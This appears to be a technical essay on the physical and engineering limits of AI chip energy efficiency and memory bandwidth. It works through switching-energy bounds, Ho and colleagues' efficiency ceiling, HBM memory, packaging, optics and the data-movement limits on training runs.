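Heat constantly disturbs the charge in a circuit. If an energy barrier E separates a switch's two states, the chance that heat pushes the switch over the barrier is about exp(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the switch is useless.

If a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles a second, the chip has 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching events a second, or 4.6 × 10²⁶ a year. To limit errors to one a year, it needs a barrier of kT × ln(4.6 × 10²⁶), or 61 kT, about 90 times the Landauer limit. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) gives a minimum twice as high for practical switches, about 2kT ln(1/error probability). Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues use a round figure of 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), in *Predictive first-principles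 simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026).

Once a switch is this reliable, making it more reliable takes little more energy. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises the barrier by only 2.3 kT, and limiting 100,000 such chips to one error a year in total would raise it from 61 kT to 73 kT.

Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so they might run on less reliable switches. *Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) puts the minimum for very noisy switching at 2.8 kT per bit of information, about a thirty-fifth of Mamaluy and colleagues' figure. But a wrong address or instruction can ruin a whole calculation, so the control circuits would still have to be reliable.

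### Adding up one operation

Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest energy at which a CMOS chip could perform one 4-bit operation. They add two terms:

- switching = energy per switch × number of switches
- wires = capacitance per unit length × average length × number of wires × V²

Each input has a range. For the wires and the supply voltage, the pessimistic end is close to current technology or industry forecasts. For the energy per switch, both ends are based on theoretical minimums.

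| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Published minimums for irreversible switching |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A lean 4-bit multiplier, up to one with ten times the circuitry |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5 to 38 nm |
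| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One per switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Low-voltage research, up to an industry forecast |

Ho and colleagues base their range for switches on the 368-transistor multiplier described earlier. They trim it to 300 transistors, since designers can usually save some by optimising the circuit as a whole. For the lower end, they assume that a tenth of these switch, which gives 30. For the upper end, they allow for ten times as many transistors, nearly all of them switching.

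Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. It depends on the insulation between the wires, and even replacing solid silicon dioxide with a vacuum would reduce it only about fourfold. Assuming a tenfold reduction is therefore generous.

Ho and colleagues combine the inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation. They repeatedly draw a random value for each input, treating every factor of ten within its range as equally likely, and calculate the energy. They also let the inputs be correlated to an unknown degree, which widens the spread of results. The geometric mean is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

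The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the paper converts its result to 16 bits. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the circuitry, so dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The paper concludes there is a 50 percent chance that efficiency gains will stop before reaching 207-fold, and the researchers' summary of the paper gives a range of 50 to 1,000-fold.

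### One case by hand

Since the ranges span large factors, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean of the two ends. For switching, that gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules × 300 switches, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. For wires, it gives

6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ m × 300 × (0.245 V)² = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

The two terms are almost equal. They sum to 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is twice the published average. The simulation gives a lower figure because in most random draws one term is well above its midpoint and makes up most of the sum.

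The next table moves one input at a time across its range and leaves the others at their midpoints.

| Input varied | Operations per joule, worst to best | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches and wires | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| Supply voltage | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 6.3 |
| Energy per switch | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 |
| Wire length | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 |
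| Wire capacitance | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 |

The number of switches matters most by far, because it multiplies both terms and has the widest range. It depends more on circuit design than on physics, so the theory of heat and information does little to narrow that range.

The most doubtful input, however, is the energy per switch. Ho and colleagues derive it from thermodynamics, not from an existing transistor design. Mamaluy and colleagues simulated a current gate-all-around transistor and found that it takes 30 to 50 attojoules to switch. The model's midpoint is 0.17 attojoules, 170 to 290 times lower. At the midpoint voltage, a transistor using so little energy would switch by moving about four electrons onto its gate, whereas today's moves about 280. With so few electrons, the random differences between transistors that already trouble designers would become much more serious.

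At the bottom of the range, a switch has a barrier of about 7 kT and would fail about once in 1,400 attempts. An operation that takes 300 switches would go wrong nearly a fifth of the time. At the midpoint, a chip as busy as the H100 would make about ten errors a second. Raising the barrier from its midpoint value to 61 kT would take only 50% more energy, so reliability is a problem mainly at the low, optimistic end of the range.

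### The gap measured in 4-bit operations

The 207-fold figure assumes that energy falls with the square of the number's length. By that rule, an H100 with a 4-bit mode would perform 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Chips sold in 2026 have 4-bit modes, so their published figures allow a direct comparison with the ceiling. NVIDIA lists 35 petaFLOP/s for Rubin without sparsity, and Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) gives over 10 petaFLOP/s within 750 watts for the company's own accelerator.

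| Chip | 4-bit operations per joule | Gap to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, converted by the square rule | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 207 |
| Rubin at 1,800 watts | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 242 |
| Rubin at 2,300 watts | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 309 |
| Rubin in a 100-megawatt data centre | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 336 |
| Maia 200 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | about 350 |

Neither chip has reached the 4-bit efficiency that the square rule predicts for the H100, even four years after its release. The rule describes multipliers, and the rest of a chip saves less from shorter numbers. Measured in the format the model describes, the gap in 2026 is therefore about 240- to 350-fold. This means that the H100 was further below the ceiling than the conversion implied, not that the ceiling has moved further away.

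Rubin uses 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. Charging one wire takes about 24 attojoules, assuming today's wire capacitance, a 0.7-volt supply and the wire length that Ho and colleagues infer for the H100. Including the transistor, each switching event uses 54 to 74 attojoules, so Rubin's energy per operation equals that of about 700 to 1,200 switching events. Reducing that number to 300, the model's midpoint, without improving the switches would make the chip only two to four times as efficient. Nearly all further gains would have to come from switches that use less energy and from shorter or lower-voltage wires.

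### How low the voltage can go

Lowering the voltage would cut both terms, because a transistor's switching energy, like a wire's, is CV². An inverter must clean up a slightly wrong input, so in the middle of its range its output has to change by more than its input does. The lowest supply voltage at which this is possible is

2 × (kT/q) × ln(1 + S/60 mV)

where q is the charge of an electron and S is the gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. For an ideal transistor, S is 60 millivolts and the minimum supply is 36. Moving one electron at this voltage stores ½ × q × 36 mV, which is exactly kT ln 2. Meindl and Davis (2000), in *The fundamental limit on binary switching energy for terascale integration (TSI)*, derived the Landauer figure from an ideal inverter working at its limit, and obtained it again by treating a wire as a noisy communication channel.

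At 36 millivolts, a transistor that is on carries only four times as much current as one that is off. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, calculated a minimum of 48 millivolts for a real manufacturing process, and a simulated chain of inverters worked at that voltage. However, the chain used less energy at a higher voltage. Below the threshold voltage, circuits slow down exponentially as the supply falls, so each calculation takes longer and every transistor leaks throughout it. In a chain of 50 inverters, total energy was lowest at 200 millivolts, and leakage energy exceeded switching energy below 180 millivolts.

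Changing the threshold does not avoid this, because a lower threshold makes the circuit faster but leakier, and in this range the two effects cancel. The most energy-efficient supply voltage is higher still when fewer of the transistors are switching, as in most real processors. *Sub-Threshold Design* mentions a ring oscillator that ran at 80 millivolts and a multiplier that needed 475 millivolts.

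Ho and colleagues take 0.1 volts as their lower bound, partly because they doubt that complex logic could work at 36 millivolts. They also cite an argument that practical circuits need about 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 more to deliver enough current. Raising the lower bound from 0.1 to 0.2 volts reduces the ceiling above by a third, from 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule to 6.1 × 10¹⁵. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 reduces it to 3.5 × 10¹⁵. The ceiling therefore falls less than proportionally as the minimum voltage rises. However, these figures hold the energy per switch constant, and in a real transistor that would rise too.

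Like Dally's low-voltage test chip, such designs need more silicon for the same work. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price. If a low-voltage version ran at a tenth of the speed, its owner would have to buy nine more chips to do the same work, and would save at most $3,000.

Redundancy does not remove the need for voltage either. Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, simulated low-voltage memory cells linked into chains so that neighbours correct one another. The time between errors grew exponentially with the square of the voltage, but more slowly than exponentially with the length of the chain. Raising the voltage therefore gave the same stability for less energy than lengthening the chain.

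### What the model leaves out

Ho and colleagues count the energy used by wires inside the arithmetic unit, but not the energy used to move data between the unit and memory. At their efficiency ceiling, an operation uses about 0.2 femtojoules. Reading one bit from separate memory chips now takes about 5,000 femtojoules, the same energy as 23,000 of those operations. A chip could therefore reach the ceiling for arithmetic and still use nearly all its energy moving data.

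Ho and colleagues also leave out leakage, after calculating that it would be small in future transistors. Leaving it out is reasonable at 0.6 volts but not at 0.1, where Zhai and colleagues found that leakage determines the result. Ho and colleagues list leakage at low voltage among the things a better model should include.

Other exclusions make the ceiling too low for AI hardware in general. The model covers digital chips that represent data by electric charge, keep memory and logic apart, and discard energy at each step. It excludes analog circuits, optical links, computing inside memory, reversible logic and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. But it allows new transistor shapes, so progress on FinFETs and their successors counts towards the 200-fold ceiling.

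For conventional chips, the optimistic inputs matter more than the exclusions. Suppose that wire capacitance stays at today's value, wires average 190 nanometres, each switch takes 1 attojoule, the supply is 0.5 volts and each operation takes 300 switches. The result is 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, only 16 to 21 times Rubin's efficiency. Even these inputs are generous. They assume that each transistor uses a thirtieth to a fiftieth of today's energy, and that wires are shorter than the 210 nanometres implied by imec's roadmap, on which the gate pitch levels off at 42 nanometres, if wires average five gate pitches. Wires would use nine-tenths of the energy, so improving the transistors further would barely help. Stacking transistors could shorten the wires and recover some of the difference.

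### Other estimates of the floor

Later papers have used the model in different ways. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the CMOS floor as about 100 femtojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. Ho and colleagues estimate 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16. Rubin and Maia 200 already use less than 100 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits, so that figure cannot be a general floor.

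*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the ceiling of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule as permanent. It multiplies this by 1 percent of the energy the Earth gives off in a year, which caps the world's computation at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Its range for that cap, from 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹, fairly reflects how little is known. Because *GATE* borrows the efficiency figure, it is not independent evidence for that figure.

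Mamaluy and colleagues are more pessimistic about digital logic. They estimate that one multiplication and addition takes 100 to 5,000 femtojoules for the logic alone. They argue that better transistors cannot bring this down to their target of 1 to 100 femtojoules, because each operation involves thousands of switching events and the wiring between switches. They propose analog circuits that do the same work with a few charge transfers. Their disagreement with Ho and colleagues is mostly about how far the energy of a switch can fall. If it stays in the tens of attojoules, Mamaluy and colleagues are right that digital chips have little room left to improve. TSMC's roadmap to 2029 still shows it falling, but at that pace it would take decades to reach the model's midpoint.

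### Comparisons with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which many authors take as proof that computing can be far more efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts current AI hardware at 10¹² operations per joule and the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude higher, which implies 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for the brain. Ho and colleagues note that 4 bits is close to estimates of the brain's precision, and at 4 bits Rubin's peak efficiency is within a factor of about two of the lower figure.

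The range is so wide because nobody knows how many operations the brain performs. Zhirnov and colleagues cite one estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, based on image processing, and another of 10¹⁹ binary transitions a second. At their figure of 30 watts for the brain, the second estimate implies about 3 attojoules per transition, a thousand times the Landauer limit. By the same measure, IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, made about 10²² transitions a second on 200 kilowatts. On these figures, the brain was only about seven times as efficient per transition, and the rest of its advantage came from achieving more with each one.

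Comparisons with the brain thus mix the efficiency of the hardware with the efficiency of the method. They are good evidence that intelligence can run on 20 watts, but weak evidence about how much more efficient a CMOS multiplier can become.

### From two orders of magnitude to six

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, treats Ho and colleagues' 200-fold figure as about two orders of magnitude of room for improvement within the current paradigm. It estimates about six orders of magnitude between the chips of the time and the Landauer limit. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits and therefore to perform 3 ×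 10¹⁹ operations. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10¹³ operations per joule of the chips of the time.

Ten erasures is the right count for the operation as a whole, but an ordinary multiplier discards information at nearly every gate. An 8-bit multiplier needs 64 AND gates before it starts adding. A circuit could get down to ten erasures only if almost all its internal steps were reversible, and at kT ln 2 per erasure it would also make errors constantly.

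If each operation uses 300 switches, each switch needs 100 kT to switch reliably, and wires use no energy, the limit is 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is close to Ho and colleagues' ceiling and about 3.6 orders of magnitude below Forethought's. Reliability accounts for 2.2 of these orders of magnitude, and the larger number of switches for the other 1.5. There is therefore room for improvement beyond the current paradigm, but engineers would need a different kind of logic to use it.

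### How many years of improvement remain

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the time left is ln(room) ÷ ln(1 + rate). The table uses 40 percent a year, the recent trend for AI chips, and 18 percent a year, the most that TSMC's roadmap implies for transistors alone.

| Room for improvement | Counted from | Years at 40% | Used up at 40% | Years at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold (low end, Ho and colleagues) | H100, 2022 | 11.6 | 2034 | 24 |
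| 207-fold (central estimate) | H100, 2022 | 15.8 | 2038 | 32 |
| 1,000-fold (high end) | H100, 2022 | 20.5 | 2042–2043 | 42 |
| 242 to 309-fold (same ceiling, measured at 4 bits) | Rubin, 2026 | 16–17 | 2042–2043 | 33–35 |
| 16 to 21-fold (roadmap-like inputs) | Rubin, 2026 | 8–9 | 2034–2035 | 17–18 |

Even a large error in the estimated ceiling changes these dates only modestly, because efficiency gains compound. At 40 percent a year, reaching a ceiling twice as high takes about two more years. The growth rate matters more. The slower rate probably fits 4-bit arithmetic better, since most of the improvement still possible there would come from reducing the energy used by each switch and its wire.

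## Is moving data a tighter limit than arithmetic?

An AI chip generating text for a single user spends almost all its time waiting for data from memory. When a chip trains a model or processes a long prompt, the bottleneck is usually arithmetic. Memory is becoming the tighter limit in more cases, because arithmetic speed has improved faster than memory speed for over a decade and because reasoning models and agents generate far more text than earlier systems did.

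### The energy of moving a bit

The energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected in 2023 still hold roughly. The table sets them beside newer ones, in picojoules.

| Step | 2023 figure | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 | at most 0.45–0.58 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from memory | 5 | 3.1–6.9 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1–10 | 6–7 (optics in the package), 19 (plug-in optics) |

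The newer figure for arithmetic divides Rubin's whole power draw by its 16-bit speed, so the arithmetic alone takes less.

The cross-chip figure follows from the capacitance of a wire. At 2 picofarads per centimetre, a wire 26 millimetres long, about the width of the largest dies, has a capacitance of 5.2 picofarads. Changing its voltage by 0.7 volts turns 1.3 picojoules into heat. With random data, the voltage changes for only half the bits, so the average is about 0.6 picojoules per bit. Smaller transistors barely reduce this energy, because neither the width of the die nor the capacitance per centimetre shrinks with them.

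Estimates of the energy per bit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) differ by about a factor of two. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a ballpark of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, or 3.1 picojoules per bit. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of three H200 GPUs, which are a version of the H100 with newer memory. The memory drew 248 watts when read at 4.5 terabytes a second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. That was about 35 percent of the GPU's power budget. The measurement is probably the better guide to a working system, since it includes standby power.

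Olgun and colleagues also built a model of memory power and checked it against the H200s. In the model, HBM4 at its full standard speed delivers data faster than the previous generation but uses almost the same energy per bit, about 6.7 picojoules. Lower supply voltages would save up to 6 percent.

The energy needed for arithmetic has fallen more than the energy needed to read memory. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), a 32-bit floating-point operation took 3.7 picojoules at the 45-nanometre node and 1.3 at the 7-nanometre node, while reading 64 bits from ordinary computer memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. Chen, Cong and colleagues write in *AI+HW 2035* (2026) that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. The H200 measurement can't confirm this, because the two-thirds of the budget outside the memory includes both arithmetic and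 the wires that move data inside the processor.

### The roofline model

The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves between the processor and memory. It sets a ceiling on speed:

speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this ceiling rises in a straight line and then goes flat, which is why engineers call it the roofline model. The line bends where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of programs to the left of the bend, and arithmetic limits those to the right.

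Rubin performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits and reads 19.2 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it must perform about 910 operations per byte read to reach its full arithmetic speed. The H100 needed about 600. At 4 bits, Rubin needs about 1,800. At 16 bits, it needs only about 210, because Nvidia gave that format fewer circuits; *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts typical accelerators at around 300.

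Nvidia listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, then lowered the figure in September without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). The advertised arithmetic speed did not change. A program limited by memory bandwidth will therefore run 13 percent slower than the first specifications implied, while one limited by arithmetic speed will be unaffected.

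### One token for one user

A model with 100 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 100 gigabytes. To generate one token, Rubin must read every parameter and perform 200 billion operations, which is 2 operations per byte read. If it is serving one user, its arithmetic units can run at only 0.2 percent of their peak.

If many users are waiting, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. It can do the same with the tokens of a prompt, because it has the whole prompt from the start.

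| Task | Operations per byte | Reading parameters | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token for one user | 2 | 5.2 ms | 0.01 ms |
| One token each for 1,000 users | 2,000 | 5.2 ms | 11.4 ms |
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 20,000 | 5.2 ms | 114 ms |

The two times are equal at about 456 users. Each then receives 192 tokens a second, and the chip produces 87,500 in total. With more users, the total stays the same and each user waits longer.

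Energy follows the same pattern. At 6.7 picojoules per bit, reading the parameters takes 5.4 joules, while the arithmetic for one token takes at most about 0.02 joules. When 456 users share the reading, it takes only 0.012 joules per token.

Training processes millions of tokens at a time, so its matrices are large. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that an H100 working at 8 bits needs square matrices about 900 numbers on a side to keep its arithmetic units busy. The same calculation gives about 1,370 for Rubin. They estimate that each GPU training Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, multiplied a matrix of 12,288 by 6,144 by one of 6,144 by 2,048. At 8 bits, that is three times as much arithmetic per byte as Rubin needs.

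### Long contexts, reasoning models and agents

The table leaves out the key-value cache, a set of numbers that the chip stores for each earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation. Every user has a separate cache, so serving more users means reading more data.

Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes up 16 gigabytes. The parameters occupy 100 of Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory, so only 11 such conversations fit. To generate one token in each, the chip must read about 280 gigabytes, which takes 15 milliseconds. It therefore produces about 750 tokens a second, less than 1 percent of what its arithmetic could support with short conversations. Developers compress the cache and spread models over many GPUs partly for this reason.

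Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents take many steps, often with long contexts. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one GPU cannot generate them in parallel. Even with all of Rubin's bandwidth and an empty cache, this model would take almost nine minutes to generate a chain of 100,000 tokens. Doubling the arithmetic speed would cut one user's waiting time by at most about a tenth of a percent, whereas doubling the bandwidth would cut it nearly in half.

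Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need larger batches to reach the same arithmetic intensity. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 specialised sub-networks in most layers and sends each token to 8 of them. Each sub-network receives one thirty-second of the batch on average, so the batch must be 32 times larger. That would be about 14,600 tokens on Rubin, which is practical only when many GPUs work together.

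Software can reduce the data moved per token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Agents take in many files and web pages, and processing this input keeps the arithmetic units busy. Ma and Patterson note that operators often process input and generate output on separate servers.

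Designers can also keep the parameters in SRAM on the processor. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at around 80 terabytes a second, according to Hashrate Index's *Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*. That speed is four times Rubin's memory bandwidth, but the 100-gigabyte model would fill 200 of these chips. The chip designers Groq and Cerebras both began with SRAM alone and later had to add external memory.

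### How high-bandwidth memory works

An HBM stack has up to 16 thin memory dies on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias connect the dies. An ordinary memory chip has 4 to 16 data pins, but an HBM4 stack has 2,048, so it can deliver far more data without running each wire much faster.

| | HBM2 | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
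| Year introduced | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Data pins | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Maximum gigabits per second per pin | 2.4 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 8 |
| Gigabytes per second per stack | 307 | 819 | 1,254 | 2,048 |
| Maximum gigabytes per stack | 8 | 24 | 48 | 64 |

Rubin uses eight stacks, so each must deliver 2.4 terabytes a second, or 9.4 gigabits per pin. This exceeds the 8 gigabits in the table, and Nvidia's original target would have needed 10.7, which may be why the company lowered it. At the modelled 6.7 picojoules per bit, reading at full speed would take about 1,030 watts, roughly half of Rubin's power rating. With Ma and Patterson's figure, it would take about 470 watts. Even that would leave much less than the full rating for arithmetic.

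HBM4E, due in 2027, will mainly increase the speed of each pin. A 2025 roadmap from KAIST, a South Korean university, projects HBM5 for about 2029, with 4,096 pins, 4 terabytes a second and 100 watts per stack. At that power and bandwidth, HBM5 would use 3.1 picojoules per bit.

### Why memory cells are hard to shrink

HBM and ordinary computer memory both use DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor accessed through a single transistor. To read a row of cells, the chip connects each capacitor to its own long wire, called a bitline, and an amplifier detects the small change in the wire's voltage.

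Suppose the capacitor has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads, the bitline has 30, and their voltages differ by 0.55 volts. Connecting them shifts the bitline by 0.55 × 10/40, or about 0.14 volts. Halving the capacitance would reduce the shift to 0.08 volts, which is harder to tell from noise, so the capacitance must stay nearly constant as the cell shrinks. A cylindrical capacitor with half the base area must be 1.4 times as tall to keep the same capacitance, and these cylinders are already dozens of times taller than they are wide.

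The cell must also hold its charge until the chip refreshes it, typically within 32 milliseconds. If the cell can lose half its charge in that time, its transistor must leak less than 0.1 picoamperes, about a hundred-thousandth of the leakage Ho and colleagues used for logic transistors. This limit makes it difficult to shorten the transistor's channel.

Progress has slowed as a result. The capacity of a DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years, according to Ma and Patterson. Manufacturers plan to stand the transistor upright beneath its capacitor and later to stack cells in layers, as they already do in flash memory.

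### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM was getting more expensive even before unexpected demand pushed up the prices of all kinds of memory in 2026. Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. Over roughly the same period, the price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half.

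Nvidia ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Each rack uses 576 stacks of HBM4, so these shipments require about 576,000 stacks a month. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so producing more of it leaves less capacity to make memory for phones and computers.

The shortage has started to affect chip designs. In August, Li (2026) reported in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that Nvidia was testing versions of its next GPU with much less memory. Buyers would need more of these GPUs to hold a large model, even if each one were just as fast. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had already identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as constraints on AI chip production.

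High-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies in the same way as HBM, could ease some of the limits on memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 gigabytes and read as fast as a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack, using up to twice the power. But each read takes microseconds to start, and repeated writing wears flash out. It would therefore suit parameters, which stay fixed while a model is in use, but not a key-value cache, which changes with every token.

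### Packaging and stacking

Manufacturers mount the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires. These wires are only millimetres long, so they need less energy than wires across a circuit board, but they all have to leave through the edge of the processor. Doubling the width and height of a die gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory connections. Larger packages with more dies help by adding edge as well as area.

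Stacking memory directly on logic makes the whole area available for connections and shortens the horizontal wires, which use most of the energy. *RPU* (2026) compares its energy model with a reported 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E. In the model, opening a row of cells takes only 0.18 picojoules per bit, each millimetre of horizontal wire takes 0.2, and each layer of the stack takes 0.15. The paper proposes a smaller memory of 768 megabytes that can be read in full more quickly. It would need 1.45 picojoules per bit but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

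A less drastic option is to put arithmetic circuits in the base die of an HBM stack. Ma and Patterson expect this to cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth. Custom stacks with denser vertical connections could also raise bandwidth. Both designs keep memory and logic on separate dies, unlike computing inside the memory itself.

### Why heat limits stacking

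Rubin's compute dies give off roughly 1 watt per square millimetre. Suppose memory dies sat between them and the cooler, joined by bonding layers 10 micrometres thick that conduct 1 watt per metre-kelvin. Each layer would add

10⁶ W/m² × 10⁻⁵ m ÷ 1 W/(m·K) = 10 K

so eight layers would make the processor 80 degrees hotter. DRAM also loses its charge faster when warm, and above about 85 °C it usually has to refresh twice as often. Placing the processor on top, next to the cooler, solves most of this, but its supply current of more than 1,000 amperes must then pass through the memory.

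Generating tokens needs little arithmetic, so a chip built for that task could run cool. With 16 users and short contexts, the 100-billion-parameter model needs 32 operations per byte. At Rubin's bandwidth, that would use 3.5 percent of its peak arithmetic rate. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic in such stacks at a low clock speed and voltage. A chip designed this way would be poor at training, so this approach favours separate chips for training and generating tokens.

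Heat also affects the efficiency of chips that are not stacked. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that Rubin would use 29 percent more energy per token if its coolant were warmed from 45 to 60 °C, mostly because hot transistors leak more current. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the paper extrapolates from a single operating point and uses the result to support a proposal for cool-running satellites.

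The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack draw 130 to 166 kilowatts. Water that warms by 10 degrees can carry the heat away at a flow of 3 to 4 litres a second. Air that warms by the same amount would have to flow at 11 to 14 cubic metres a second, which is why these racks use liquid cooling.

### Copper and light

Bandwidth falls steeply with distance. A Rubin GPU exchanges 19.2 terabytes a second with its own memory, 3.0 with other GPUs in its rack, and about 0.45 with the network outside the rack. The last two figures come from PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, which also reports that Nvidia had lowered the in-rack figure from 3.6 and raised the external one.

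Inside the rack, thousands of copper cables carry the data. At the frequencies of a 200-gigabit link, current flows only in the outer 0.3 micrometres of a copper wire, so the resistance is high. Losses also compound with length, so a cable that loses nine-tenths of the signal's power in the first metre loses nine-tenths of the remainder in the second. Faster signals lose more, and passive copper links at these speeds reach only a metre or two. Optical fibre loses less than a tenth of the signal's power in a kilometre.

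Most optical links use plug-in modules at the edge of the circuit board. The electrical signal has to cross the board to reach the module, which needs power-hungry circuits to clean it up. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light beside the chip, in the same package. Nvidia said in 2025 that this reduces the electrical loss from about 22 decibels to 4, and the power of a 1.6-terabit connection from 30 watts to 9, or from 19 picojoules per bit to 5.6. Meta reported that the optics in Broadcom's co-packaged switches used about 65 percent less power in tests, at a little under 7 picojoules per bit. Both reductions are larger than the factor of two that TSMC claims.

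In 2026, co-packaged optics is entering use in switches that connect racks, including Nvidia's Spectrum-6, while copper still links the GPUs within Rubin racks. The direct power saving is modest. If a GPU's traffic needs six plug-in modules across the network, replacing them all would save 126 watts, or 5 to 7 percent of the power a Rubin GPU uses. A larger benefit could come later if cheap optical links let GPUs in several racks work together as closely as those in one rack do now.

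### Limits on the largest training runs

Developers divide a training run among GPUs by giving them different examples, different parts of each matrix, different layers or different expert sub-networks. Adding GPUs reduces each one's share of the arithmetic, but the amount of data it must exchange shrinks more slowly. Beyond some number of GPUs, they sit idle for part of the run while they wait for data from one another.

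Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how data movement limits training runs lasting three months. In their model, with H100s in groups of eight on a standard network, efficiency falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. In 2024 they estimated that this was about 100 times the size of the largest run to date.

| Hardware | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
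|---|---|---|
| H100s, standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| In-server link speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

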